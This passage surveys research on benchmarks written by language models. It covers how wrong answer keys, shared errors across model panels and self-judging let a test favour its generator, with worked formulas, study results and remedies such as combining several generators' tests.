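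A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which a small program checks every step against fixed rules. The program rejects a false step even if both models share the mistake. But a model can still make a mistake when it translates the question from ordinary language. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A model that states a problem about integers in terms of natural numbers can therefore prove an answer to a different problem. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the question, and the method doesn't work for most questions outside mathematics and programming.

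A panel of models sounds like several independent opinions, but it rarely is. With n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. With ρ at 0.39, they were worth 2.2 independent judges. The nine agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those, although people often disagree on such items, so some of the 29 may be defensible. Smarter ways of combining the votes barely helped. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes/no questions about writing systems. Had a generator made those mistakes in a key, the panel would have approved all 172.

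Panels are more useful for choosing which keys people should check. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) flagged 134 of 1,500 questions about images because all the usable answers from their three models agreed with each other and contradicted the key. They treat these only as candidates for review, since when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time.

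Land and Bikel use the answers of 114 models to find wrong keys. For each question, they fit one curve in which the strongest models always match the key and another in which they never do, and flag the question if the second fits better. GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most strongly flagged questions had wrong keys. It did so by weighing the verdicts of several strong models, so the 95% partly measures agreement among models. The method misses a wrong key when the strongest models all share the generator's mistake, because their answers then match the key.

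Human experts can catch these shared mistakes, but answer keys written by experts also need checking. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics tests, three of them written by experts. On one of those three, CMT-Benchmark, they repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped another, and GPT-5.6's score rose from 61% to 87%. Sometimes the key was right but the marking was wrong, as when an automatic marker gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equal expression √6P/18.

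The choice of questions to audit can also favour a model. To save effort on four of the tests, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6 had failed on every attempt. This review could find wrong keys that had lowered GPT-5.6's score, but it skipped any that GPT-5.6 had matched. GPT-5.6 led Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two of those four tests before the corrections and on all four afterwards. It may be the best of the three at physics, but an audit that started from all three models' failures would be better evidence of that.

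*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which corrects a test of word meanings, uses models to flag doubtful keys, which people then decide by a two-of-three vote. It suggests also reviewing a random sample of the keys that no model flagged. In the invented example, the copy of the generator would leave 880 keys unflagged, 120 of them wrong. A builder who reviewed only the flagged keys would miss all 120, while an expert who checked 50 of the unflagged keys at random should find about seven wrong ones.

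## Measuring whether a test favours the model that wrote it

Wrong answer keys can raise a generator's score on its own test. So can questions on its strongest subjects, or wording it interprets easily. The score alone doesn't show whether any of this happened. A generator that scores 90% may have written an easy test, on which other models will also do well, or it may be the best model. To find out whether the test favours its writer, a researcher has to compare the generator with other models, both on that test and on one the generator did not write.

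### A definition that allows for difficulty

In their SILENCER study, Yuan and colleagues define self-bias with two formulas:

relative score = the model's accuracy / the mean accuracy of a set of reference models

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test

Suppose a model scores 72% on a test it wrote and the reference models average 60%, so its relative score is 1.20. On a human-written test of the same subject, it scores 55% and the reference models average 50%, which gives 1.10. The self-bias is the difference, 0.10. The model scored 17 points higher on its own test, but it would have scored 66% there if its relative score had stayed at 1.10. So 11 of the 17 points reflect an easier test, and the other 6 count as self-bias.

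The result depends on which models serve as references. In the earlier field of 1,000 facts, the generator scored 100% on its own test, A scored 95% and B scored 80%. Over the whole field, which can stand in for a fair human-written test, the generator and A each scored 60% and B scored 70%. The generator's self-bias is 0.05 if A is the only reference model and 0.39 if B is. A knows mostly the same facts as the generator, so the test favours both, and comparing the generator only with A misses most of its advantage.

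Easy tests also hide self-bias. If the reference models average 95%, no model can have a relative score above 1.05. A model with a relative score of 1.10 on the human-written test would then show negative self-bias even if it got full marks on its own test. A result near zero is therefore weak evidence against self-bias when most models score close to the maximum.

### How much the generators gained

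Yuan and colleagues had seven models write tests with BenchMaker, the system that makes a generator check its answers repeatedly. The seven included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model took every test and also served as a reference model. The human-written tests for comparison were MATH and, for language understanding, MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, these are gains of about 6 and 3.5 percentage points, enough to change the order of two closely matched models. The seven models were also the references, so their relative scores on any test average exactly 1, and the generator's gain equals the other models' combined loss. On the average mathematics test, the other six models lost about 0.017 each.

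In a larger experiment, the researchers drew the reference models from a pool of 16 and added a test of common sense. They also tried AttrPrompt, a simpler way of writing questions. Like BenchMaker, it varies the topics, but it does not check the answers.

| Method | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| AttrPrompt | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

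Self-bias was higher without the answer checks in two of the three subjects. This is only weak evidence that wrong answer keys cause much of the bias, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

The human-written test can distort the measurement if models have seen its questions in training. Some of the seven models did relatively badly on almost every model-written test, whichever model wrote it, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models had been trained on parts of MATH or MMLU-Pro. In the invented case, if contamination had raised the model's human-test score from 55% to 60% and left the reference mean at 50%, its relative score on that test would have been 1.20 and its self-bias would have been zero. Conversely, a model that has not seen the human-written test scores low on it relative to references that have, so its self-bias comes out too high.

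To check this explanation, the researchers used ConStat, a method that predicts a model's score on the human-written test from models' scores on newly generated tests. It flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding, and the flagged models were the ones with negative results. This match is not independent confirmation, because ConStat flags a model that does better on the human-written test than on generated tests, and the same pattern produces a negative bias in the formula. A model could also show this pattern for another reason, such as handling the style of human exam questions unusually well.

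### Splitting self-bias into parts

Yuan and colleagues then estimated how much of the advantage comes from wrong answer keys, the choice of questions and the wording. For each, they changed one feature of the human-written test and measured how much the model's relative score rose.

| Part | Change to the human-written test | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | The model's own answers replace the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
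| Question domain | The model's questions replace the human ones, with new wording and an independent key | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | The model rewords the human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Sum of the parts | | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias measured directly | | 0.103 | 0.058 |

In mathematics, the published shares are 67% for wrong keys, 18% for question domain and 15% for style. In language understanding, they are 80%, 11% and 9%. These are shares of the sum of the three effects, which exceeds the directly measured self-bias by a third in mathematics and by almost a fifth in language understanding, so they are not exact shares of the self-bias itself. The effects probably overlap, because a generator that already gets a mark on a question through a wrong key cannot get a second mark on it through familiar wording.

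The estimate for wrong keys may also be too high for a real model-written test, because it comes from human-written questions in MATH and MMLU-Pro. These questions are hard, so a model may well make more mistakes when writing keys for them than for its own tests, where a checking model judged 88% of the keys correct. Each extra mistake is another chance for the model's answer to match its own error in the key.

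The same checking model, OpenAI's o3-mini, stood in for human annotators throughout this part of the work. To measure the effect of question domain, it reworded the models' questions and supplied the "independent" key. Two of the seven generators, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are also OpenAI models. If o3-mini makes some of the same mistakes as they do, part of the apparent effect of question domain is really an effect of wrong keys. The ordering of the effects still looks safe, because in both subjects the figure for wrong keys is more than three times the next largest.

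### Writing the test and judging the answers

Many tasks, such as translation, have no single correct answer, so the model that writes the test often judges the answers too. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* measures self-bias in this setting with three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts per language. All three translated them, and the model that wrote each text then scored the translations, including its own.

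The study uses ranks instead of accuracies:

self-bias = the model's rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

First place is rank 1, so a negative self-bias means that a model ranks better on its own test than on the others. Averaged over four languages, Gemini's mean rank was 1.22 on its own test, 1.51 on GPT-4.1's and 1.46 on Claude's. The average of the last two is 1.48, so Gemini's self-bias was 1.22 − 1.48, or −0.26. Each of the three models came first on the tests it had written and judged.

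The researchers ran two further versions to separate writing from judging. In one, the model wrote the texts and MetricX-QE, an independent program for scoring translations, judged. In the other, people had written the texts and the model only judged.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judged the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
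| Did both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Judging had a larger effect than writing for all three models. Adding judging to writing increased self-bias in each of them, which is consistent with the paper's conclusion that the two effects compound. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves slightly more when they only judged than when they did both. Only Claude's figures clearly support the conclusion, though the comparison is loose because the texts differed between the two versions.

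A generator gains some of its advantage by avoiding texts it would translate badly. Translations scored better when a model had to supply one along with each text than when it wrote the text alone, but the improvement was large only for Gemini. On texts in Bemba, a language of Zambia, Gemini's error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7, while GPT-4.1's fell from 5.3 to 4.8 and Claude's from 4.1 to 3.9. Gemini, at least, apparently chooses texts it can translate when it must also supply the translation, much as a generator working from memory writes factual questions it can answer. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the self-bias remained when the models wrote only the texts.

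#### The language of the test

The language the model writes in makes a large difference. The table gives results for tests that each model both wrote and judged. For the chat tests, the models wrote open-ended prompts instead of texts to translate.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba into English | −0.59 | −0.20 | −0.62 |
| English into Bemba | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
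| Aymara into English | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.62 |
| English into Aymara | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Chat in Bemba | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Chat in Korean | 0.07 | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| Chat in English | −0.02 | −0.21 | 0.01 |

The models favoured themselves strongly only when they had written the texts in Bemba or Aymara, an indigenous language of the Andes, and not when the translation went the other way. Models have seen little text in these languages. The paper's explanation is that each model falls back on a few habits of its own, and then translates text with those habits better than its rivals do. In English, all three write fluently and show fewer such habits.

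Some of the texts were barely usable because the model got stuck repeating the same words. This happened in 22% of Gemini's Aymara and Bemba texts, 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeats a single word dozens of times, and Gemini's translation turns it into an ordinary sentence about using phones for various activities. Gemini removed such repetition only slightly more often than the other two models. It kept the repetition in 90% of its translations of such Aymara texts, and the others kept it in 94%. Repetition cannot explain Claude's self-bias, which was the largest overall, because Claude never got stuck. Claude's advantage seems to have come mainly from judging.

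The paper describes self-bias in English and Korean chat as near zero. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was almost as large in English as in Bemba. For translation between major languages, the effects may be small because the scores were too close to the maximum to differ much. Nearly every translation from Chinese into English scored close to the maximum of 6, and on Gemini's test, Gemini averaged 6.000 and the other models averaged 5.998. The results for English into Bemba are better evidence that self-bias is smaller when a model writes in English, because translating into Bemba is hard enough for scores to differ.

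#### Peer models as the standard

The rank-based measure needs no human-written test, which is an advantage in languages that have few. It compares a model's rank on its own test with its average rank on tests written by the two other models, but those tests favour their own writers too. Suppose three models are equally good and each ranks first on its own test. Each then has an average rank of 2.5 on the other two tests, which gives a self-bias of −1.5. Neutral tests would give each model an average rank of 2, so only −1 comes from the model's own test favouring it, and the remaining −0.5 comes from the other tests favouring their writers. The measure can therefore detect self-bias but tends to exaggerate it.

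The three models largely agreed on how to rank models that were not judging. On the Bemba tests, each ranked Gemma 3 27B first among three open models, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B last. The average ranks were also similar, except that GPT-4.1 placed Qwen3 somewhat differently from the other two. Self-bias may matter much less if neither the generator nor a closely related model is among the test takers.

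### The generator's relatives

Self-bias strictly concerns a model on its own test, but a test may also favour the generator's relatives. They can be related in different degrees:

- **Same model.** The test taker is the generator, so it has the same knowledge and the same habits.
- **Inheritance.** One model learned from the other, either by starting from its weights or by training on its output. Vicuna, which trained on conversations with ChatGPT, inherited from a model made by a different developer.
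- **Same family.** The models come from one developer and probably share training data and methods, but neither necessarily learned from the other.

The advantage should shrink from the first to the last. But a company's name is a poor guide to which other models a model was built from. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the seven models in the SILENCER study, began as a Qwen model and was then trained on output from DeepSeek's, so it is related to models from two companies.

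Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) collected data on model families in *BenchBench*, an academic study unrelated to the blog project of the same name described earlier. They summarised four human-written tests, covering computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, as lists of topics and terms. Six models then wrote new tests from these summaries, with quotas for difficulty and format. The researchers repeated this in nine variants, some in Chinese and some involving images. A panel of ten models answered the questions.

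The result is a table with a row for each test taker and a column for each generator. Each cell M(a, g) holds the average score of test taker a on the questions of generator g. The family gap for a test taker is

mean of M(a, g) over generators in its own family − mean of M(a, g) over all other generators

If a model scores 90% on its own family's test and averages 86% on the others, its family gap is 4 points. Unlike the SILENCER study's definition of self-bias, this formula does not adjust for test difficulty, so the gap could arise because the family wrote an easier test, on which every model would score higher.

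Zheng and colleagues report that family effects were measurable but usually modest, and that they varied by subject and family. They give full figures for the English computer science test, for which they added Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast as both generators and test takers. The second column below shows the published gap. The third is a rough allowance for difficulty, calculated from their figures by comparing the whole panel's accuracy on each generator's questions with its average accuracy on the other generators' questions.

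| Family | Family gap (points) | How much easier its questions were for the panel (points) | Gap after subtracting difficulty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

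Before adjusting for question difficulty, six of the eight families did better on their own questions, which looks like mild self-bias. After the adjustment, the gaps for every family except Claude are within about a point of zero, and some change sign. Qwen3's models did badly on Qwen3's questions because those questions were hard for all the models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the exception, scoring 79% on its own questions and 88% on the other generators' questions. Difficulty explains only about a third of the difference. Some of the rest may be chance, because the score on its own questions is based on 243 answers and is uncertain by about five points either way. There is no sign here that Claude benefited from having written the questions.

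These figures cannot show whether the advantage depends on how closely the test taker is related to the question generator. Claude, Grok and Doubao each had only one test taker, the model that wrote the questions, so their gaps measure only a model's advantage on its own test. The GPT figure combines GPT-5 mini, which wrote the questions, with GPT-4.1 mini, which did not. Separate figures would show whether GPT-5 mini had the larger advantage.

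The filtering may explain why the gaps are so small. Zheng and colleagues removed about 11% of the 16,669 questions, including those that a checking model judged to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct. This would remove many of the wrong answer keys that Yuan and colleagues identify as the main source of self-bias. Two people reviewed about 150 of the generated questions, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in only 3.4%.

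Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the roughly 22% of answers that a program could not check, and it could have marked Gemini's answers too generously. This would raise Gemini's scores on every generator's test, so it would cancel out when one average is subtracted from the other and would not show up in the family gap.

#### Good generators and good test takers

Zheng and colleagues also used these data to compare the generators' skill. Generators with more rejected questions tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong test takers from weak ones. The correlation between the share of invalid items and average discrimination was −0.62, but most of that comes from one generator, GPT-5 mini, which had both the fewest rejected questions (3.5%) and the highest discrimination. Without it, the correlation shrinks to about −0.15. Faulty questions plausibly weaken a test, but the six generators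 are too few to establish how closely the share of invalid items and discrimination are related.

Skill at writing tests was also only loosely related to skill at taking them, with a rank correlation of 0.37 among models that did both. The MathDuels contest found something similar for mathematics problems. This evidence too comes from a handful of models. If the pattern holds more widely, a test builder could get a good test without using the strongest model in the comparison, whose self-bias would matter most.

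### Cases where the generator had no visible advantage

Three other projects checked for an advantage or published results that allow a check, and none found that the generator benefited.

Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues (2024) built *ProMQA*, a test about cooking videos. The test taker receives a recipe and a video of somebody following it, then answers questions such as whether the cook has missed a step. GPT-4o wrote the questions from written descriptions of what happened in each video, and people checked every question and answer. For a separate check on bias, Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote questions, both models answered both sets, and a person marked the answers from 0 to 100.

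| Test taker | GPT-4o's questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro's questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.0 | 12.7 |

Both models scored lower on their own questions than on each other's. Comparing the gap between the models on each set removes the effect of one set being harder. GPT-4o led Gemini by 8.8 points on its own questions and by 23.7 points on Gemini's. If each set favoured the model that wrote it, GPT-4o's lead should have been larger on its own questions.

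Hasegawa and colleagues do not give the number of questions in this check. If there were 50 from each generator, every score would be uncertain by about ten points either way, and the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage. They suggest that a model gained nothing from having written the questions because it wrote them from text but had to watch the video to answer them. They also found no sign that either model favoured its own answers as a judge. GPT-4o's lead was 5.9 points when GPT-4o marked the answers and 6.9 points when Gemini did. This result differs from that of the translation study, perhaps because comparing an answer with a key requires less judgement than rating a translation.

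*HypoTermQA* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2024) tests whether models notice that a term does not exist. One question is how an alley-oop, a real basketball play, differs from a "turbo-jump dribble", which GPT-3.5 invented. A model passes if it questions the invented term and fails if it explains how to perform the move. GPT-3.5 wrote the main test. To check whether the choice of generator mattered, the researchers had Llama 2 70B write another 180 questions by the same method.

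Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both did better on the questions Llama 2 had written, so those questions were probably easier. Measuring self-bias therefore requires reference models, since Llama 2's results alone would have looked like self-bias. It is hard to judge from so small a set whether Llama 2 gained more than GPT-3.5. Only about 60 of the 180 questions contained an invented term, and models usually passed fewer than one in ten of those, so a single answer could noticeably change the result.

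Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel point out that the bias could run in either direction. GPT models might do well on GPT-3.5's questions because the words are familiar, or badly because GPT-3.5 invented the terms that were most plausible to it. The second possibility would apply to any test designed to trick the test taker, since a generator may be best at fooling models like itself. The researchers also found that judges tended to favour answers from their own model.

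AutoBencher, whose generator was a version of GPT-4, allows a rougher check. GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of the generator, scored about 90% as high as the best model on both AutoBencher's economics test and the human-written economics questions in MMLU, according to the scores Li and colleagues list. AutoBencher's test therefore does not seem to have favoured it. This check covers only one subject and compares GPT-4 Turbo with a single top score instead of an average over many reference models.

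### Why the results differ

The studies differ in where their answer keys came from, and this fits the pattern of results fairly well.

| Study | Source of the answer key | Sign that the test favoured its writer |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The generator's own answers | Clear, 0.06–0.14 |
| Zheng and colleagues | The generator's own answers, after removal of suspect questions | Little or none |
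| Hasegawa and colleagues | Descriptions of the video, checked by people | None |
| Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel | A web search confirming that the term does not exist | None clear |
| Li and colleagues | Wikipedia articles | None in economics |
| *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* | No key | Clear in languages with little training text |

When the answer key comes from a document, a search or a person, the generator cannot gain much by repeating its own mistakes. SILENCER's split kept the questions the same and changed only the key, so it supports this explanation more directly than the comparison between studies does. The studies in the table also used different models, subjects and formats, any of which could contribute to the differences in their results.

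The studies that found no effect may well have used too few questions to detect one. Excluding the effect of wrong answer keys, SILENCER's figures leave a bias of at most 0.045 from question domain and style combined in mathematics, and 0.014 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, a bias of 0.045 equals 2.7 percentage points. A researcher would need roughly 2,500 questions in each of the two tests to measure the generator's relative performance that precisely. HypoTermQA had only 60 relevant questions, too few to detect such an effect, and ProMQA's check probably could not have detected it either. Their results are evidence against a large advantage but are compatible with a small one.

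The translation study shows that a generator can have an advantage on its own test even without an answer key, at least when it writes poorly and its habits become part of the test. The closest equivalent in an English test might be a specialised subject in which the generator has only a few stock ideas, but none of these studies tested that.

To check whether wrong keys favour the generator, a builder can have an expert write independent keys for a random sample of the questions, then score every model on that sample with each set of keys. In the earlier invented example, the generator scored 88% and an unrelated model 65% with the generator's keys, and both scored 78% with correct keys. With those two as the reference models, the generator's relative score falls from 1.15 to 1.00 when the keys change, so the wrong keys had raised it by 0.15. This comparison needs no second test, because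 the questions stay the same. It cannot detect an advantage from the choice of topics, and measuring that requires either a human-written test or questions from another generator.

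## Reducing the advantage and reporting the result

A test usually favours its generator less if other models write some of the questions. In their SILENCER study, Yuan and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure with four remedies. Three change individual questions, and the fourth sets how many questions to take from each generator.

### The four remedies

Suppose models A, B and C write a mathematics test together.

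1. **Pooling topics.** Each model lists attributes that a question could have, such as its topic or the number of reasoning steps, with possible values for each. Each model then reads all three lists, drops attributes that don't suit the task, merges duplicates and fills gaps. It writes its questions from the merged list, so A may have to write about a topic that only C thought of.
2. **Paraphrasing.** A randomly chosen model rewrites each question without changing its meaning. The draw includes the author, so with three models about a third of the questions go back to the model that wrote them.
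3. **Recalibrating the key.** All three models answer each rewritten question and explain their reasoning. The author reads these answers alongside its original key and decides on a final answer.
4. **Weighting.** A program gives each model's test a weight and draws questions for the finished test in proportion.

To set the weights, the program starts with equal ones and calculates each model's average relative score over the three tests. It then correlates these averages with the scores on each single test. With r as that correlation, a test's new weight is proportional to

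max(0, r) + 0.000001

A test with a correlation of 0.9 therefore gets three times the weight of one with 0.3, and a test with a negative correlation gets almost none. The new weights change the averages, so the program repeats the calculation until the weights stabilize.

Yuan and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the more accurate generators, or to those with less estimated self-bias. The correlation with measured self-bias was 0.86 for weights based on agreement, 0.53 for those based on estimated self-bias, and 0.34 for those based on accuracy.

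### What each remedy contributes

The table shows results for tests written with BenchMaker. The last column gives the correlation between models' scores on the generated test and their scores on a human-written one, averaged over the three subjects.

| Version | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding | Self-bias, common sense | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator, no remedy | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.71 |
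| Pooled topics only | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrasing only | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 | 0.71 |
| Recalibrated keys only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 | 0.74 |
| All three, tests combined with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.83 |
| All three, tests combined with adjusted weights | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement comes from combining the generators' tests. The three changes to individual questions lowered average self-bias from 0.104 to 0.082. Combining the tests with equal weights lowered it to 0.016, and adjusting the weights lowered it to 0.007. Yuan and colleagues don't report a combined test without the three question changes, so it is unclear how much worse the result would be without them. The full procedure uses about 30% more tokens than the original method.

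Recalibrating the keys removed only 8% of the self-bias in mathematics, 27% in language understanding and 7% in common sense, even though wrong keys were the largest source of self-bias. This may be partly because the model that wrote a question still decides its final key. With o3-mini as the judge, the share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and it fell slightly for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

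Part of the drop in self-bias also follows from how Yuan and colleagues define it. If the generators were the only reference models, their relative scores would average exactly 1 on any test, so their average bias on a combined test would be zero even if the test favoured one generator and penalised another. The researchers drew their reference models from a larger pool, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

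The correlation with human-written tests is therefore better evidence. It rose from 0.655 to 0.833, averaged over BenchMaker and the simpler AttrPrompt. The combined tests had the same number of questions as the originals, so test length doesn't explain the rise.

Adding generators helps with either kind of weighting.

| Number of generators | Self-bias, equal weights | Self-bias, adjusted weights | Agreement, equal weights | Agreement, adjusted weights |
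|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.925 | 0.949 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.937 | 0.955 |

With three generators, adjusting the weights makes almost no difference, because three sets of scores are too few to show which test is an outlier. Going from three generators to five halves the self-bias even with equal weights. Writing more questions does not reduce it; when Yuan and colleagues raised the number per subtopic from 50 to 200, self-bias with equal weights stayed at 0.021.

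### What the generators all miss

A combined test can cover only facts that at least one of its generators has learned. In the earlier example of 1,000 facts, the original generator had learned 600. Adding questions from model A, which has learned mostly the same facts, would raise the number covered to 630, while adding questions from model B instead would raise it to 820. A test builder limited to two generators should therefore choose two that have learned different facts. Even with model B, questions about the remaining 180 facts would have to come from documents or people.

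Mistakes that all the generators share also remain, because every answer that the author reads during recalibration will match its wrong key. Measuring self-bias won't reveal these mistakes, because it compares the models with one another and a shared mistake gives none of them an advantage. No measure of agreement between the models can detect them either. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the probability that a whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer.

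A majority vote can also reject a correct answer when many models choose the same wrong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. So the vote missed a right answer given by at least one model on about 14% of the questions, though a few of those answers were probably lucky guesses. SILENCER's author model reads the reasoning behind each answer instead of counting votes, so it may recover some correct answers that a vote would reject, but the small rise in correct keys suggests that it doesn't recover many.

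### Removing text that resembles the generator's other text

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* tests a remedy that needs only one generator. Its filter keeps the texts that show the fewest of the model's own habits, which the study blames for part of the self-bias in its translation tests:

1. The generator writes four times as many texts as the test needs.
2. A program compares each text with all the others by the same model, using chrF, a measure of shared character sequences.
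3. It averages the five highest similarities for each text.
4. It keeps the quarter of the texts with the lowest averages.

The researchers took 200 texts per language from each model and compared the 50 least self-similar with the 50 most self-similar and with 50 chosen at random. The table shows results averaged over translation from Aymara and Bemba into English. Negative numbers indicate self-bias.

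| Texts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model wrote the texts, independent program judged* | | | |
| Most self-similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Least self-similar | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| *Model wrote the texts and judged* | | | |
| Most self-similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
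| Least self-similar | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

The random texts are the fairest comparison, because a builder who didn't use the filter would get something like them. With an independent judge, the filter removed just under a fifth of the self-bias for Gemini and GPT-4.1. Claude's self-bias was small to begin with and disappeared. The study describes the effect as strongest for Gemini and GPT and more modest for Claude, but its figures show the largest change for Claude. The filter must do more than remove texts in which a model got stuck repeating a word, because Claude wrote none of those.

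When the generator also judged, the filter still reduced Gemini's self-bias, but it hardly changed Claude's and slightly increased GPT-4.1's. Choosing different texts does not stop a model from preferring its own translations. Having an independent program or a person judge would probably help more, and the builder could still filter the texts as well. The filter may also help little in English, where the same study found that a model's texts were not clearly more similar to one another than to other models' texts.

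### Leaving each model's own questions out of its score

A simpler design has several models write tests and doesn't count any model's score on its own. Take these invented scores, in percent:

| Test taker | A's test | B's test | C's test | Average of all three | Average without own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 | 76 | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| B | 80 | 88 | 77 | 81.7 | 78.5 |
| C | 79 | 80 | 86 | 81.7 | 79.5 |

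The model that wrote each test scores highest on it. Averaging the scores from all three tests nearly cancels these advantages and leaves the models within half a point of one another. If the builder instead excludes each model's score on the test it wrote, C moves into the lead and A falls furthest behind, because A gains the most from its own test.

C's lead is misleading, however, because the three models are no longer scored on the same tests. C's test appears to be the hardest, because the two models that didn't write it average 76.5% on it, compared with 79.5% for A's test and 79% for B's. C is the only model whose result excludes that test.

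One way to avoid this problem is to compare each pair of models on the test that neither of them wrote:

- A and B on C's test: B leads, 77 to 76.
- B and C on A's test: B leads, 80 to 79.
- A and C on B's test: C leads, 80 to 78.

B wins both of its comparisons, although C had the higher average. With more models, the builder can fit all the remaining scores at once, using

score = ability of the test taker + easiness of the test

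and choosing the values that make the squared errors as small as possible. For these six scores, A's test comes out 0.7 points easier than average, B's 1.0 points easier and C's 1.7 points harder. The adjusted scores are 79.0 for B, 78.7 for C and 77.3 for A. Xu and colleagues follow the same principle in MathDuels, where no model attempts its own problems and a Rasch model allows for their difficulty.

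B's lead over C is now only 0.3 points. If each test had 500 questions, chance alone could move any of these scores by about three and a half points either way. The builder should report that the tests can't show whether B or C is better, and should be cautious even about ranking A last.

These scores also show a weakness in SILENCER's weighting. The scores on A's test correlate negatively with the average, so A's test loses nearly all its weight in the first round, and B's test does too after a few more. The finished test consists almost entirely of C's questions, and C wins by about nine points. Yuan and colleagues offer a proof that the weights reach the same final values from any starting point, but this example contradicts it. Each pair of tests correlates negatively here, so a program that started with all the weight on A's test would leave it there. Equal weights are safer for closely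 matched models, because SILENCER needs generators whose abilities differ by more than their self-bias. That was probably true of the seven generators in the experiments.

#### Examination by several models in turn

Bai and colleagues used this design, which they call peer-examination, with ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and Vicuna. Each model wrote 100 questions and marked the other three models' answers. The cells show the percentage of answers that got full marks.

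| Test taker | Average | Rescaled average | Bard's test | ChatGPT's test | Vicuna's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 98.0 | 99.7 | 100 | 98 | 96 | – |
| Vicuna | 79.6 | 99.3 | 99 | 98 | – | 42 |
| ChatGPT | 78.6 | 98.9 | 100 | – | 95 | 41 |
| Bard | 77.3 | 97.8 | – | 99 | 92 | 41 |

Claude leads by 18 points on the plain average because it is the only model that skipped Claude's test, on which the others scored 41% or 42%. Bai and colleagues corrected for this by setting the best score on each test to 100 and scaling the others to match, which shrinks Claude's lead to 0.4 points. Rescaling removes the distortion but can't make the tests more informative, because the models differ by only a few questions on most of them.

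In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 35 questions each, answer all 420 and score the answers from 1 to 10. They excluded the scores that models gave their own answers, but kept models' answers to their own questions. On average, models scored only 0.04 points higher on their own questions than on the rest. Individual models varied much more, from 0.41 higher for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.47 lower for Grok 4.1 Fast, though some of that may reflect how hard each model's questions were.

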